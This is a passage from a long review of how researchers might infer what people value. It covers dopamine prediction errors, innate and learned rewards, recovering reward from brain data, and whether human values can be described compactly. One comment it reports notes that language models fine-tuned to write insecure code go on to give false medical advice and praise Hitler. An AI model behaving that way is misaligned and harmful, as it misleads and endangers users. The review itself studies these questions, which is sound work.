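where r is the reward for the step, V(s) is the value the agent expected from the state it left, V(s′) is the value of the state it reached, and γ is the discount factor. If δ is positive, the algorithm raises V(s). If δ is negative, the algorithm lowers it.

If a forager finds food worth 2 at a place where it expected nothing, the prediction error is 2. After many visits, the value of the place has risen to 2, so eating the food gives an error of 2 − 2 = 0. The error now occurs when the forager unexpectedly arrives at the place, before it eats, and equals 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it then finds the food gone, the error is −2.

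In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported the same pattern in the midbrains of macaques. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward. These neurons fired as usual when a fully expected reward arrived and less when it failed to arrive. Steinberg and colleagues later tested whether dopamine causes learning by repeating Kamin's experiment while using light to stimulate the rats' dopamine neurons. These rats did learn about the second cue.

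The size of the dopamine response depends on how much the animal values a reward, which may not be proportional to the reward's physical size. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) offered two monkeys choices between gambles and guaranteed amounts of juice. On one day, a monkey valued an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml as much as a guaranteed 0.76 ml, so the value it placed on 0.76 ml was halfway between the values it placed on 0.1 and 1.2 ml. They used further gambles to plot value against juice volume, and the curve was steepest in the middle.

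The researchers then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without choosing. In each gamble, the better outcome was 0.15 ml above the average. The neurons' response to that outcome was about twice as large for the medium gamble (0.5 or 0.8 ml) as for the small or large one, as the slope of the curve predicted. Responses to the worse outcome showed no clear relationship with the curve across the neurons as a whole, perhaps because dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that they have little room to slow down. The value inferred from choices therefore agreed with the dopamine signal, at least for better-than-expected outcomes.

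Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between dopamine and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they also list results that the temporal-difference theory can't explain. Dopamine neurons that connect to different regions behave differently, and many don't carry reward prediction errors. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats also followed errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animals. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes dopamine signals for errors in predicting actions. Dudhabhate and Costa expect neuroscientists either to improve the theory substantially or to abandon it.

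### Rewards made inside the brain

Mineault and colleagues stress that all rewards are ultimately internal. The juice an experimenter gives an animal in a laboratory becomes a reward only through the brain's response to it. Rewards also have many components, including food, water, sleep, sex, parental care, affection and social recognition.

Many of these rewards fade as the body's needs are met. A simple model treats thirst as the square of the shortage of water, and reward as the drop in thirst. If a man is three glasses short, the first glass lowers his thirst from 9 to 4, a reward of 5. The second gives 3, the third gives 1, and a fourth would give −1. The reward from food fades less completely than the reward from water, since the body can store fat for later. Dopamine follows these changes. When an experimenter makes a particular food less valuable to an animal, the animal's dopamine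 response to that food drops at once.

Rewards also change with age and social setting, so Mineault and colleagues warn against assuming a single fixed reward function even for one person.

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes that people also choose their own reward functions. An agent picks a goal, counts reaching it as a reward of 1, and plans accordingly. It picks goals that it expects to bring positive prediction errors, so a goal loses its appeal once the agent can reach it reliably, just as someone who has solved a maze doesn't want to keep walking to the exit.

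Gershman cites evidence that fits this idea. In a gambling task, people's ratings of their own happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors. People also tend to prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower. These studies were not designed to test the theory, and other explanations are possible. If the theory is right, a reward function fitted to a month of someone's behaviour would capture the goals they had that month but miss the rule by which they choose new ones.

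### How money and song become rewarding

Nobody is born wanting money, and temporal-difference learning offers one explanation for how people come to want it. Suppose a girl can exchange a coin for a sweet worth 2 on her next move. Having the coin is then worth 2, and with a discount factor of 0.9, finding one unexpectedly gives a prediction error of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The coin has a value, but its reward is still zero. If she learns that the sweet shop has closed for good, the coin's value falls to zero too.

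Alternatively, the coin could become rewarding in itself, and she would keep collecting coins even with nothing to buy. Nobody knows how much this happens with money. Weber and colleagues (cited by Mineault and colleagues) speculate that the brain handles money through the same pathways as food, another reward people can keep accumulating.

The clearest example of a learned reward comes from the zebra finch. A young male memorises an adult tutor's song, then practises thousands of times until he can reproduce it, without being given food for singing well. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues measured dopamine in young finches as they practised (*Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, 2025). Dopamine rose during successful attempts and fell during unsuccessful ones, according to the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning*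 (2025).

The timing of the dopamine changes as the song becomes fixed. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* reports that dopamine rises at the start of each song phrase in birds about 89 days old, but not at 70 days. Similarly, dopamine in a trained monkey shifts from the juice to the cue that predicts it, but a finch has no external cue, so the cause may be different.

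The finch's brain needs some way to compare what he sings with what he remembers. Some neurons in the hearing regions of his forebrain respond when experimenters distort his song as he sings, but not when they play him the same distorted song while he is silent. One of these regions connects to the dopamine neurons. When experimenters activated that connection each time an adult bird sang a syllable at a certain pitch, he learned to avoid that pitch.

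Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, built a model of how the memory could turn into a reward:

1. While the young bird listens to his tutor, a circuit in the forebrain receives both the sound and timing signals from the region that will later control his singing.
2. The circuit learns to cancel the sound it expects at each moment, until the tutor's song produces very little activity.
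3. When the bird sings, a correct note cancels and a wrong one leaves some activity over. The leftover activity is the error.
4. Reinforcement learning then favours ways of singing that keep the error small.

The researchers compared four versions of the circuit with recordings from adult finches during normal singing, singing with bursts of noise over half of the syllables, and singing after the birds had lost their hearing. The version that learned through inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, matched the recordings best. Its error signal was good enough to train a simple program to copy real finch songs. Because the recordings came from adults, they don't show that young birds acquire the signal this way.

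If the model is right, the genome supplies a rule for turning a heard song into a reward, and the tutor supplies the song, so two brothers with different tutors would have the same rule but different rewards. The reward also depends on who is listening. Asterisk reports that the error signals are sharp when a bird practises alone, but the same circuits suppress them when he sings to a potential mate.

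### Steven Byrnes's two-part brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a general account of how innate rewards give rise to learned ones. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts life with little useful content and builds a model of the world from experience. By his rough estimate, it makes up 96% of the brain. The genome specifies most of the steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. This subsystem produces innate reactions, as well as the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

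The steering subsystem can't contain concepts such as "colleague", yet a scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed. Byrnes explains this with circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one of the steering subsystem's reactions from activity in the learning subsystem.

Laughter shows how this could work. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no serious ones, as when a parent tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the cortex and strengthens its connections to those that were active just before the baby laughed. As the child grows up, the assessor also forms strong connections to neurons that represent teasing, puns and awkward silences. It can then trigger laughter in situations that the innate circuit could not recognise. Byrnes suggests there are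 hundreds or thousands of assessors, including one that predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, much like a value function.

An earlier computer model shows that simple innate signals can teach concepts. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman gave a program a detector for one object making another move. The program used it to learn what hands look like, then learned to judge where people were looking by assuming that eyes tend to follow hands.

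Some of the biology also fits. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, cited in Asterisk, found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put elaborate instructions there. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and much else, so the variety of cells isn't specific evidence for elaborate rewards. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre and could train many assessors separately.

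Asterisk's article is sympathetic to Byrnes but calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Nobody has shown that Thought Assessors exist as he describes them or worked out which circuits produce which human social instincts. The division is also not absolute, because the steering regions can still rewire themselves to some extent.

According to Byrnes, all human goals come ultimately from fairly simple innate circuits. The same could be true of the finch, but nobody could work out which song he is trying to sing from those circuits alone, because the memory of the song is in the learned part of his brain. A researcher who wanted an adult's current reward function would therefore have to read both the innate and the learned parts.

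### Recovering reward from prediction errors

Mineault and colleagues suggest a shortcut. If dopamine carries the prediction error, a researcher who also knows the animal's value function can rearrange the formula:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

For example, if δ is 0.5, V(s) is 2, V(s′) is 1 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 0.5 + 2 − 0.9 = 1.6.

Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this calculation doesn't assume that the animal plans well. It uses the animal's own expectations, including the wrong ones. For example, the forager never visits B because it wrongly believes there is no food there, so its choices suggest that it doesn't want the food. If an experimenter puts it at B and it eats, the prediction error is 2 and the value it expected was 0, so the recovered reward is 2.

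The method could also show whether money is rewarding in itself. When the girl finds a coin, δ is 1.8 and the coin's value is 2, so the recovered reward is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, which means she wants the coin only for the sweet. A positive result would mean the coin itself had become rewarding.

Both examples require the value function, which is harder to measure than dopamine. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) may have found part of it in mice. The researchers let mice smell an odour, then stimulated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region. Over time, a type of neuron there called D1 began to respond to the odour but not to the dopamine itself. A value signal should behave this way, since it predicts a reward without responding to it.

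The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons in untrained mice with seven different patterns of light. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it ended, much as a prediction error does when value suddenly rises or falls. The circuit appears to subtract recent value from current value without having to learn how.

The same experiment gave an estimate of the discount factor, γ. If value (V) stays constant and no reward arrives, the prediction error is γV − V. If V is 2, the error is −0.2 when γ is 0.9 and −0.94 when γ is 0.53, so the level of dopamine during steady stimulation depends on γ. Campbell and colleagues fitted a more exact version of this relationship and estimated γ at 0.53 per second. They cite one earlier study that found 0.56 and another that found about 0.9.

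This disagreement affects the recovered reward. In the first example, if each step takes a second, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.53 raises the recovered reward from 1.6 to 1.97. The error grows with the value of the next state, so a discount factor that is too low makes states that only lead to rewards look rewarding themselves.

Errors in the value function have a different effect. Suppose the researcher's estimate is V(s) + h(s), where h is an unknown function of the state. The recovered reward is then

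δ + [V(s) + h(s)] − γ[V(s′) + h(s′)] = r + h(s) − γh(s′)

The recovered reward is the true reward plus a potential-shaping term, with −h as the potential, so it predicts the same behaviour. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, if the researcher overestimates the value of one state by 1, the recovered reward is 0.9 too low for entering that state and 1 too high for leaving it. So if researchers know V only up to an added function of the state, they know r only up to potential shaping. The same ambiguity remains when they infer the reward from a softmax agent's choices.

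In the extreme case, a researcher ignores the value function and treats dopamine itself as the reward. Take the forager that knows about the food and picks B 69% of the time. The value of A is the 1.55 it earns on average, and the value of B is 2. The prediction errors are then:

| Move | True reward | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.25 |
| A to C | 1 | −0.55 |
| B onwards | 2 | 0 |
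| Chance of picking B if this is the reward | 69% | 69% |

The prediction errors explain the forager's choices perfectly but assign no reward to the food. A researcher who used them as the reward function could wrongly conclude that the forager wants to be at B.

Measuring the value function well enough to avoid this would require knowing how firing rates relate to value. According to Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, recordings can be used to measure the sizes of the differences between values if the relationship is linear, but they give only the order of the values if the firing rate merely rises with value. In the linear case, two states of known value would be enough to set the scale, and one could be the end of a trial, where the value is zero.

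Another obstacle is that dopamine signals reflect more than one kind of error. If a neutral light surprises a rat and produces an error of 0.2, and the light has no value before or after, the formula gives it a reward of 0.2. Even a perfect value function would not correct this, because the error was about the light, not its value. In people, Kishida and colleagues, cited by Dudhabhate and Costa, found that dopamine combined errors about the actual reward with errors about the reward that a different choice would have brought. Mineault and colleagues present the method as a possibility, and say that a full solution would have to account for this variety and for how the signals change with the animal's internal state and over time.

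### Comparing artificial networks with the brain

Another approach starts with artificial neural networks, whose loss functions are known because researchers chose them. The researchers train several networks on different objectives and see which one ends up most like the brain. The usual comparison has four steps:

1. Show the same pictures to an animal and to a trained network, and record the activity in both.
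2. For some of the pictures, find the weighted sum of the network's units that best predicts each recorded neuron.
3. Use those weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining pictures.
4. Score the network by how accurate the predictions are, and compare it with networks trained on other objectives.

The method has revealed a lot about perception. Networks trained to recognise objects develop responses similar to those in the visual areas monkeys use for the same task. Networks trained without labels predict responses in these areas equally well, which is encouraging because no animal learns from millions of labelled pictures.

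The Brain-Score benchmark ranks networks in this way. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues plotted its visual scores on nine datasets and found that they had stayed flat for six years, while networks became far better at recognising objects. If the method could identify the brain's loss functions, scores should have risen as researchers tried better candidates.

They suggest that the networks may all be too similar, the scores may not separate good candidates from bad ones, and the measurements may be too noisy. The regression in step 2 often has more weights than observations. With 1,000 units and 100 pictures, for example, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, so the score depends partly on how the software chooses among them. Small changes in the scoring method can alter the ranking.

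Researchers used two networks, one trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English, to predict people's brain activity as they listened to podcasts. The two networks did equally well, even though the listeners spoke only English and so were not translating from German. Both objectives presumably lead a network to represent grammar and meaning, and a brain that represents them too will resemble either network. The researchers therefore warned against treating the success of the next-word network as evidence that the brain learns by predicting words.

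Better experiments could help. Researchers can find pictures on which two networks predict different brain responses and show them to the animal, much as an experimenter can choose tests that distinguish between reward functions. They can also silence neurons and check whether the network predicts the effect. Work of this kind in flies has used the fly's wiring diagram to help trace the processing from the senses to particular behaviours.

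Even complete success in the visual cortex would reveal only how the brain learns to see. Two people with the same visual loss function can want different things. Finding out what they want would require comparable results for the regions that handle reward and decisions, but Mineault and colleagues say that good artificial models of these regions are often lacking.

### Combining behaviour with brain data

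Researchers could also add brain recordings to inverse reinforcement learning. In the Bayesian version, they would multiply in one more likelihood, that of the recordings:

P(reward function | data) ∝ P(reward function) × P(choices | reward function) × P(recordings | choices, reward function)

The forager might want either the food behind B or simply to be at B, and both reward functions predict its choices equally well. But B has a value of 2 if the forager wants the food and 0 if it wants the place, because in the second case it has already received its reward. Suppose a recording at B indicates a value of 1.8, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5. This result is about 600 times as likely if the forager wants the food as if it wants the place. One well-calibrated recording could therefore distinguish the two reward functions, which no number of choices in the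 same environment could do.

Mineault and colleagues found that researchers had hardly explored this combination. Most studies infer a reward function from behaviour alone and compare it with brain activity afterwards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach with freely moving mice. Modelling each reward as a skewed distribution of possible values matched the dopamine recordings better than modelling it as a single number. The paper doesn't claim that its method recovers a unique true reward.

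In earlier work on the same mice, a simulated agent that used their dopamine as its reward reproduced their sequences of actions. This could happen even if dopamine is a prediction error, as the table of prediction errors shows. A match between dopamine and an inferred reward is therefore weak evidence that either one is what the mouse wants.

Tracing innate circuits avoids some of these problems because it starts with the mechanism. Asterisk describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory, which identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact after mice are reunited. David Anderson's laboratory found a different group of hypothalamic neurons that combine a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating. Other researchers have tickled rats to find the circuits for their laughter-like calls.

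These studies can show which terms belong in a reward function, such as time spent alone, but not how heavily each is weighted relative to the others. To find out how many hours of isolation outweigh a missed meal, an experimenter would have to make mice choose between company and food, or record a signal that combines the two needs. Researchers have studied the circuits for food closely, partly to treat obesity, but they understand much less about those for affection, parental care and social recognition.

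A complete reading of the brain's reward would still leave open what is good for the person. Zhu describes a model of addiction in which the reward that drives learning is a mixture of long-run and short-run utility:

reward = λ × long-run utility + (1 − λ) × short-run utility

The weight λ on long-run utility falls when something reminds the person of the drug. Suppose a cigarette has a short-run utility of 5 and a long-run utility of −3 for a smoker who wants to quit. If λ is normally 0.5, smoking has a reward of 1. If seeing a packet lowers λ to 0.2, the reward rises to 3.4. Brain recordings could reveal these numbers and show when the packet is affecting the smoker. They could also distinguish this model from another that predicts the same choices. But Zhu argues that no brain or behavioural data can establish that the long-run utility is the one that counts.

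## Can what a person cares about be given a compact description?

A compact description of what a person cares about is a short specification that also covers situations nobody has recorded. Without that coverage, even a complete record of what rewards her brain would be little use to an AI system. The objectives described so far range from the cyclist's two penalties to the 360 million parameters of the Google Maps model, and nobody knows how large a whole person's objective would be.

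### Three meanings of "compact"

People who argue about this often have different things in mind:

- **Few dimensions.** The person's reward is a weighted sum of a small number of features, so a few weights are enough to specify it.
- **Short description length.** A short computer program could calculate the reward from plain facts about the world, without borrowing anyone's concepts.
- **Short for a reader who has the concepts.** A few sentences would be enough for someone who already knows what "friendship" and "fairness" mean.

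If the cyclist dislikes only steep blocks, her objective is compact in all these ways. Suppose instead that she only wants to feel safe. Her reward still has one dimension, and a friend would understand it at once, but a program would have to calculate the feeling from the traffic, the street lighting and the look of the people on the corner. Abbeel and Ng make a similar point in a footnote about driving. The true reward might be "our personal happiness", which is easy to state in English, but nobody knows how to write it as a function of the cars' positions.

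The number of dimensions also depends on which features the researcher starts with. Any objective has a single dimension if one of the features is "how much the person would like this". A low count therefore means little unless the features are easy to compute.

### The genome argument

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Most of its instructions concern parts of the body other than the brain. The brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses, too many for the genome to specify individually. The genome also can't contain a separate reward for every situation a person might meet, so whatever it specifies about hunger, pain and affection must be fairly brief.

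The 2026 post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* builds on this idea by proposing that evolution routed motivation through a few narrow channels, so that a tiny genetic change could alter one part of an animal's behaviour. The channels might be the ones between Steven Byrnes's steering and learning subsystems. They would compress many reward-related quantities into a small number, k, and only those k numbers would drive behaviour. This compression loses information, which the post suggests is one reason human values look inconsistent. Its author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

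The genome limits the description length of innate drives, but it doesn't limit them to a few dimensions. A thousand drives with a thousand bits each would take up only 125 kilobytes. If each of Byrnes's hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors counts as a dimension, his theory fits k = 1,000 better than k = 10.

### How many demonstrations would it take?

The post uses a theorem to show how much the number of dimensions matters. Abbeel and Ng proved that their apprenticeship algorithm performs almost as well as the expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number m of demonstrated trajectories satisfies

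m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features, γ is the discount factor, and ε is how far the program's total reward may fall short of the expert's. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this gives about 120 million trajectories for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000. The post concludes that if we need at least 20 billion samples to learn complex values, "we are doomed".

The theorem doesn't support "at least", because it gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient, and fewer may also be. The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%, but Abbeel and Ng measure ε in units of total reward. With rewards of up to 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total can reach 100, so ε = 0.1 is 0.1% of the maximum. A 10% tolerance means ε = 10, which makes the numbers 10,000 times smaller.

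The gap between 10 and 1,000 features is also mostly a product of the proof. Abbeel and Ng required the estimate of each feature's expected total to be accurate to within ε/(2√k), so more features called for more precision. However, they also assumed that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. If every feature's total is off by no more than 5, the total reward is off by no more than 5 too, however many features there are. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used this kind of estimate for a different algorithm and found that the number of trajectories need only grow with the logarithm of k. They believe the same holds for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The table shows how much difference this makes, if there are no errors other than those due to limited data:

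| Bound (γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05) | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, ε = 10 | 11,000 | 19,000 |

Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the requirement by 177 under the older bound and by 1.8 under the newer one.

The data needed in practice can be far less than either. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a simulated grid with 64 features. Their bound with a 10% tolerance gives about 100,000 trajectories for that grid, but a few were enough to come close to the expert's performance. In a driving simulator with 15 features, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible, and the program learned every style.

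These experiments support a weaker version of the post's claim. On the grid, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when the researchers specified in advance which features mattered. But all of these figures are about matching the expert's performance, not recovering the expert's reward. They also assume that somebody has already written down the features, which for driving were lanes and distances to other cars. Finding the features that describe what a whole person cares about may take most of the effort.

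### How many dimensions appear in preference data?

The post also cites evidence that human preferences have few dimensions. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 550,000 pairs of responses to prompts. People or GPT-4 had marked one response in each pair as better. A language model represents a response as a list of numbers, 2,048 in the smaller model they used and 4,096 in the larger. They subtracted the rejected response's numbers from the preferred one's and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can serve as a reward function that scores a response by its position along that direction.

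The first direction did about as well as a reward function trained in the usual way. On a standard test, it picked the better response 73.5% of the time with the smaller model and 86.9% with the larger one, compared with 73.3% and 86.2% for the trained function. Some later directions were specialised. One picked the more humorous response 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the trained function. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 directions, and most of the good ones were among the first 40.

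This is weaker evidence about human values than it looks. The lists of numbers came from models that developers had already trained to score responses, and that training had probably lined up the largest differences with what people prefer. The analysis also doesn't show what the thousands of directions after the first 100 contain.

The post's other source, *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), is weaker still. Chaudhury copied internal activity from a fine-tuned language model into the version before fine-tuning. Copying four components of the activity at one layer reproduced almost all of the shift towards responses that people prefer. The experiment used one pair of small models and 80 pairs of responses. The paper is also inconsistent about the four components' share of the variance, which is about 15% in the text but 98.6% in the table.

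Neither study looked at how individuals differ. *LoRe* (2025) assumes that each user's reward is a mixture of a few reward functions shared by all users, so a new user needs only a few weights. If this worked well, it would be good evidence that people differ in only a few ways. But Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, report that a bug in the data preparation affected LoRe's published accuracies. When they ran the method on corrected data, it memorised its training examples and did 3 percentage points worse on new ones than an off-the-shelf reward model.

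Eldagla and colleagues modelled each user's reward as one direction shared by everyone plus a personal adjustment. They fitted this model to comparisons of chatbot responses by 200 people, who had typically made about 225 comparisons each. An off-the-shelf reward model predicted 64% of new choices, and the shared direction predicted 67%. The personal adjustments made no measurable difference, even for people who had made at least 250 comparisons. Allowing up to 20 dimensions instead of one didn't help either.

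The method can find individual tastes when they are strong. In a test with artificial users who often wanted opposite things, a user's own direction predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another user's did. Eldagla and colleagues note that the result doesn't rule out weaker preferences, or ones the model represents differently.

A single shared dimension predicts 67% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing, so it fails to predict a third of them. Some of that third is noise, and some may be individual preference that nobody has managed to extract. People may also want similar things from a chatbot while disagreeing about religion, money and how to raise children.

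Counting the dimensions of preferences works better when researchers already know how many there are. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) modelled the preferences of trained programs that pursued objects with 10 features. The model's fit improved up to 8 dimensions and then levelled off.

### Short descriptions in words

Psychologists have long described people's values with short lists. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a standard classification of 19 values. It gives each person a score for each value, based on their answers to 57 questions, and collects these profiles from 959 Americans. The scores are useful only to someone who knows what the values mean, so the profile's brevity depends on the reader's concepts.

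Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much of the predictive information in a person's ratings a short written profile retains. One language model read some of a person's ratings, such as judgments of which comments were hateful, and described the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. On four large datasets, the profiles provided more than 70% of the improvement that the original ratings provided over knowing nothing about the person.

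Sorensen and colleagues then tried to replace individual profiles with a few shared ones. Assigning each person to one of two profiles kept 60% of the improvement for ratings of toxicity and 51% for a survey of political and social opinions. With eight profiles, the predictions were about as good as with one for each person. People didn't fall into groups as clearly in their judgements of hate speech and moral questions. The researchers can't tell whether views on these topics have more dimensions or the method failed to find the right groups.

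A written description can also replace a great deal of data. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write criteria explaining why one response was better in each of 70 pairs. They kept about 60 criteria that overlapped as little as possible. A model with 8 billion parameters that used these criteria scored 80.9% on a test of judging responses, while a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the information needed for alignment is highly compressible.

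But the judge scored about 74% without any criteria, so the criteria added less than 7 points. The rest of its accuracy came from what the model already knew. The same may be true of constitutional AI, which trains a model using a short list of written principles. The post on bottlenecks suggests that constitutional AI worked better than expected because preferences have few dimensions. Another explanation is that the model had already learned what "harmful" and "honest" mean from an enormous amount of text.

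If a compact description relies this heavily on the reader's knowledge, someone has to check that its words mean the same thing to the reader as to the person it describes. *From Weights to Words* (2026) gives dimensions of choice plain names, which would let people inspect and correct them. These dimensions captured a large fraction of the variation that the best possible set of the same size would capture. However, this is variation among the options, which can differ in ways nobody cares about.

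A short description can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations* (2026) analyses a simplified task defined by five unknown numbers. A precise description of all five is worth 106 demonstrations to a learner that has seen none, and 103 to one that has seen 100. A precise description of only three is worth little at first, because almost all the error comes from the other two. As the learner picks up the other two from demonstrations, the description's worth rises towards about 60 demonstrations. A brief statement of someone's main values might similarly become more useful once an AI system had also watched that person's behaviour.

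### A simple reward and a complicated life

Readers of the post challenged the inference that values are simple if they can be represented in few dimensions. One commenter had supported it with further evidence from language models trained to do something narrowly bad, such as write insecure code. These models also begin to give false medical advice and praise Hitler, and one or a few directions in their internal activity often control the change. The commenter suggested that a model's whole understanding of morality might therefore occupy a very small space.

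Another commenter replied that such a direction only measures where something falls on a scale of goodness that the model already represents. A model probably has a single direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants with one 16-bit number to an alien who had never heard of them. The first commenter accepted that the concept itself must be in the model's weights and suggested an upper limit on its size. A model with 8 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 8 gigabytes and stores much else, so a decent approximation of goodness must take up less than that. This limit is over ten times the size of the genome, so it leaves room for values far more complicated than any innate drive.

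A brief set of drives can produce such values because a person also learns from decades of experience. One reader compared this with machine learning, where a simple loss function and complicated training data can produce a complicated model. The male zebra finch, which learns its song from a tutor, is a small biological example. The same reader doubted that the genome's size explains any simplicity in human values, because every effective learning algorithm favours simple solutions anyway. The reader thought human values are not particularly simple, but are small enough to leave some of the brain's spare capacity unused.

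The reader added that a description is useful only if someone can work out its consequences in a reasonable time. With unlimited computing power, a few bits might be enough to specify anyone's values, because simple physical laws ultimately produced both the drives and the experience, and one could simulate the universe up to the person's birthday.

Beren Millidge has given a speculative account of how experience turns into values, drawing on neuroscience and machine learning. In his account, innate rewards strongly guide people who are starving or in danger, but give little guidance once they are fed and safe. People then rely on concepts such as loyalty and fairness, which they learn mostly through language and culture. Praise and blame attach good or bad feelings to these concepts, and the feelings spread between ideas that people keep hearing together. For example, someone who joins a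 party for its tax policy may come to care about its position on nuclear power, although the two are logically unrelated. A description of hunger, pain and affection would not be enough to predict this.

Millidge nevertheless considers human values highly compressible, even if nobody can specify them exactly. AI systems learn from much of the same language as people, so they can form similar concepts, and a short description could refer to those. This argument agrees with the experiments on written profiles and criteria, but it does not support the idea that a short description would be enough for a reader who had no concepts to start from.

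Even a short and accurate description of someone's innate rewards might be a poor target for an AI system. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin defines a person's reward function as the innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad when learning what to value. This definition leaves out books, sports and particular friends, which people have to learn to value. Butlin then asks whether a life with a lot of reward would be good for the person who lived it.

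There is some reason to think that what a person cares about can be described compactly in terms of rewards. A life high in reward would contain plenty of food and little injury, as well as real friendships if social rewards depend on them. Some psychologists also think that making progress in learning is rewarding, in which case the person would gain knowledge and skills too.

But Butlin also gives reasons for doubt. The brain produces its own reward signals, so stimulating someone's brain directly might give them a high-reward life. If reward is the same as pleasure, a life spent in a machine that simulated pleasant experiences would also be high-reward, but many philosophers think that life would not be good. Finally, people seem to learn values through several systems. If these have different rewards, a person has no single reward function to describe, and the idea of a reward function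 may not fit people at all.

### Working out some values from others

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, takes a position between these views. People care about far more than they ever get the chance to show. Someone may never have met a scorpion and still very much want not to have one in the bedroom. An AI system therefore has to predict most of a person's values from a few, which de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem. Statistics can solve it for music, where millions of listeners have left records, but not for a new technology or a disaster that has never happened.

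People solve the problem easily in many cases. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy, and scorpions sting. Many values are connected like this, because people value one thing for its effect on another. In simplified form, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum, over everything o affects, of (expected value if o happens − expected value if it does not)

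where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the expectations use the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −10 and not having it a value of 0. She believes that a vaccination would lower her chance of flu from 15% to 5%, and she doesn't value the injection for its own sake. Its value to her is then (0.05 × −10) − (0.15 × −10) = 1.

The calculation also works backwards. An observer who sees Miriam get vaccinated and knows what she believes about vaccines can infer that she dislikes flu, and predict that she will value other things that prevent it. De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning can miss this by treating vaccination as a reward in itself. That would be the same mistake as concluding that the forager wants to be at B when it wants the food behind B.

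If most human values work this way, a description needs to list only the basic ones. The rest follow from beliefs about what causes what. An AI system could learn most of those beliefs without studying the individual, because nearly everyone shares them, as with beliefs about scorpions. The description would again be short because the system already knew a lot.

It is unclear how many values are basic. De Font-Reaulx's examples of what people care about include fast cars, freedom of speech and Liverpool scoring a goal. A Liverpool supporter and a supporter of their local rivals Everton could have the same innate drives and beliefs about the world and still want opposite results when the teams play each other. A description of each person's values would need a separate entry for their team, or an account of how they came to support it. The zebra finch's song and money that has become rewarding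 in itself would also need their own entries.

False beliefs cause another difficulty. If someone smokes only because they wrongly think it is harmless, the formula correctly predicts that they will want cigarettes. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should help them get cigarettes or act on what they would want if they knew smoking was harmful.

### Tests that could separate these views

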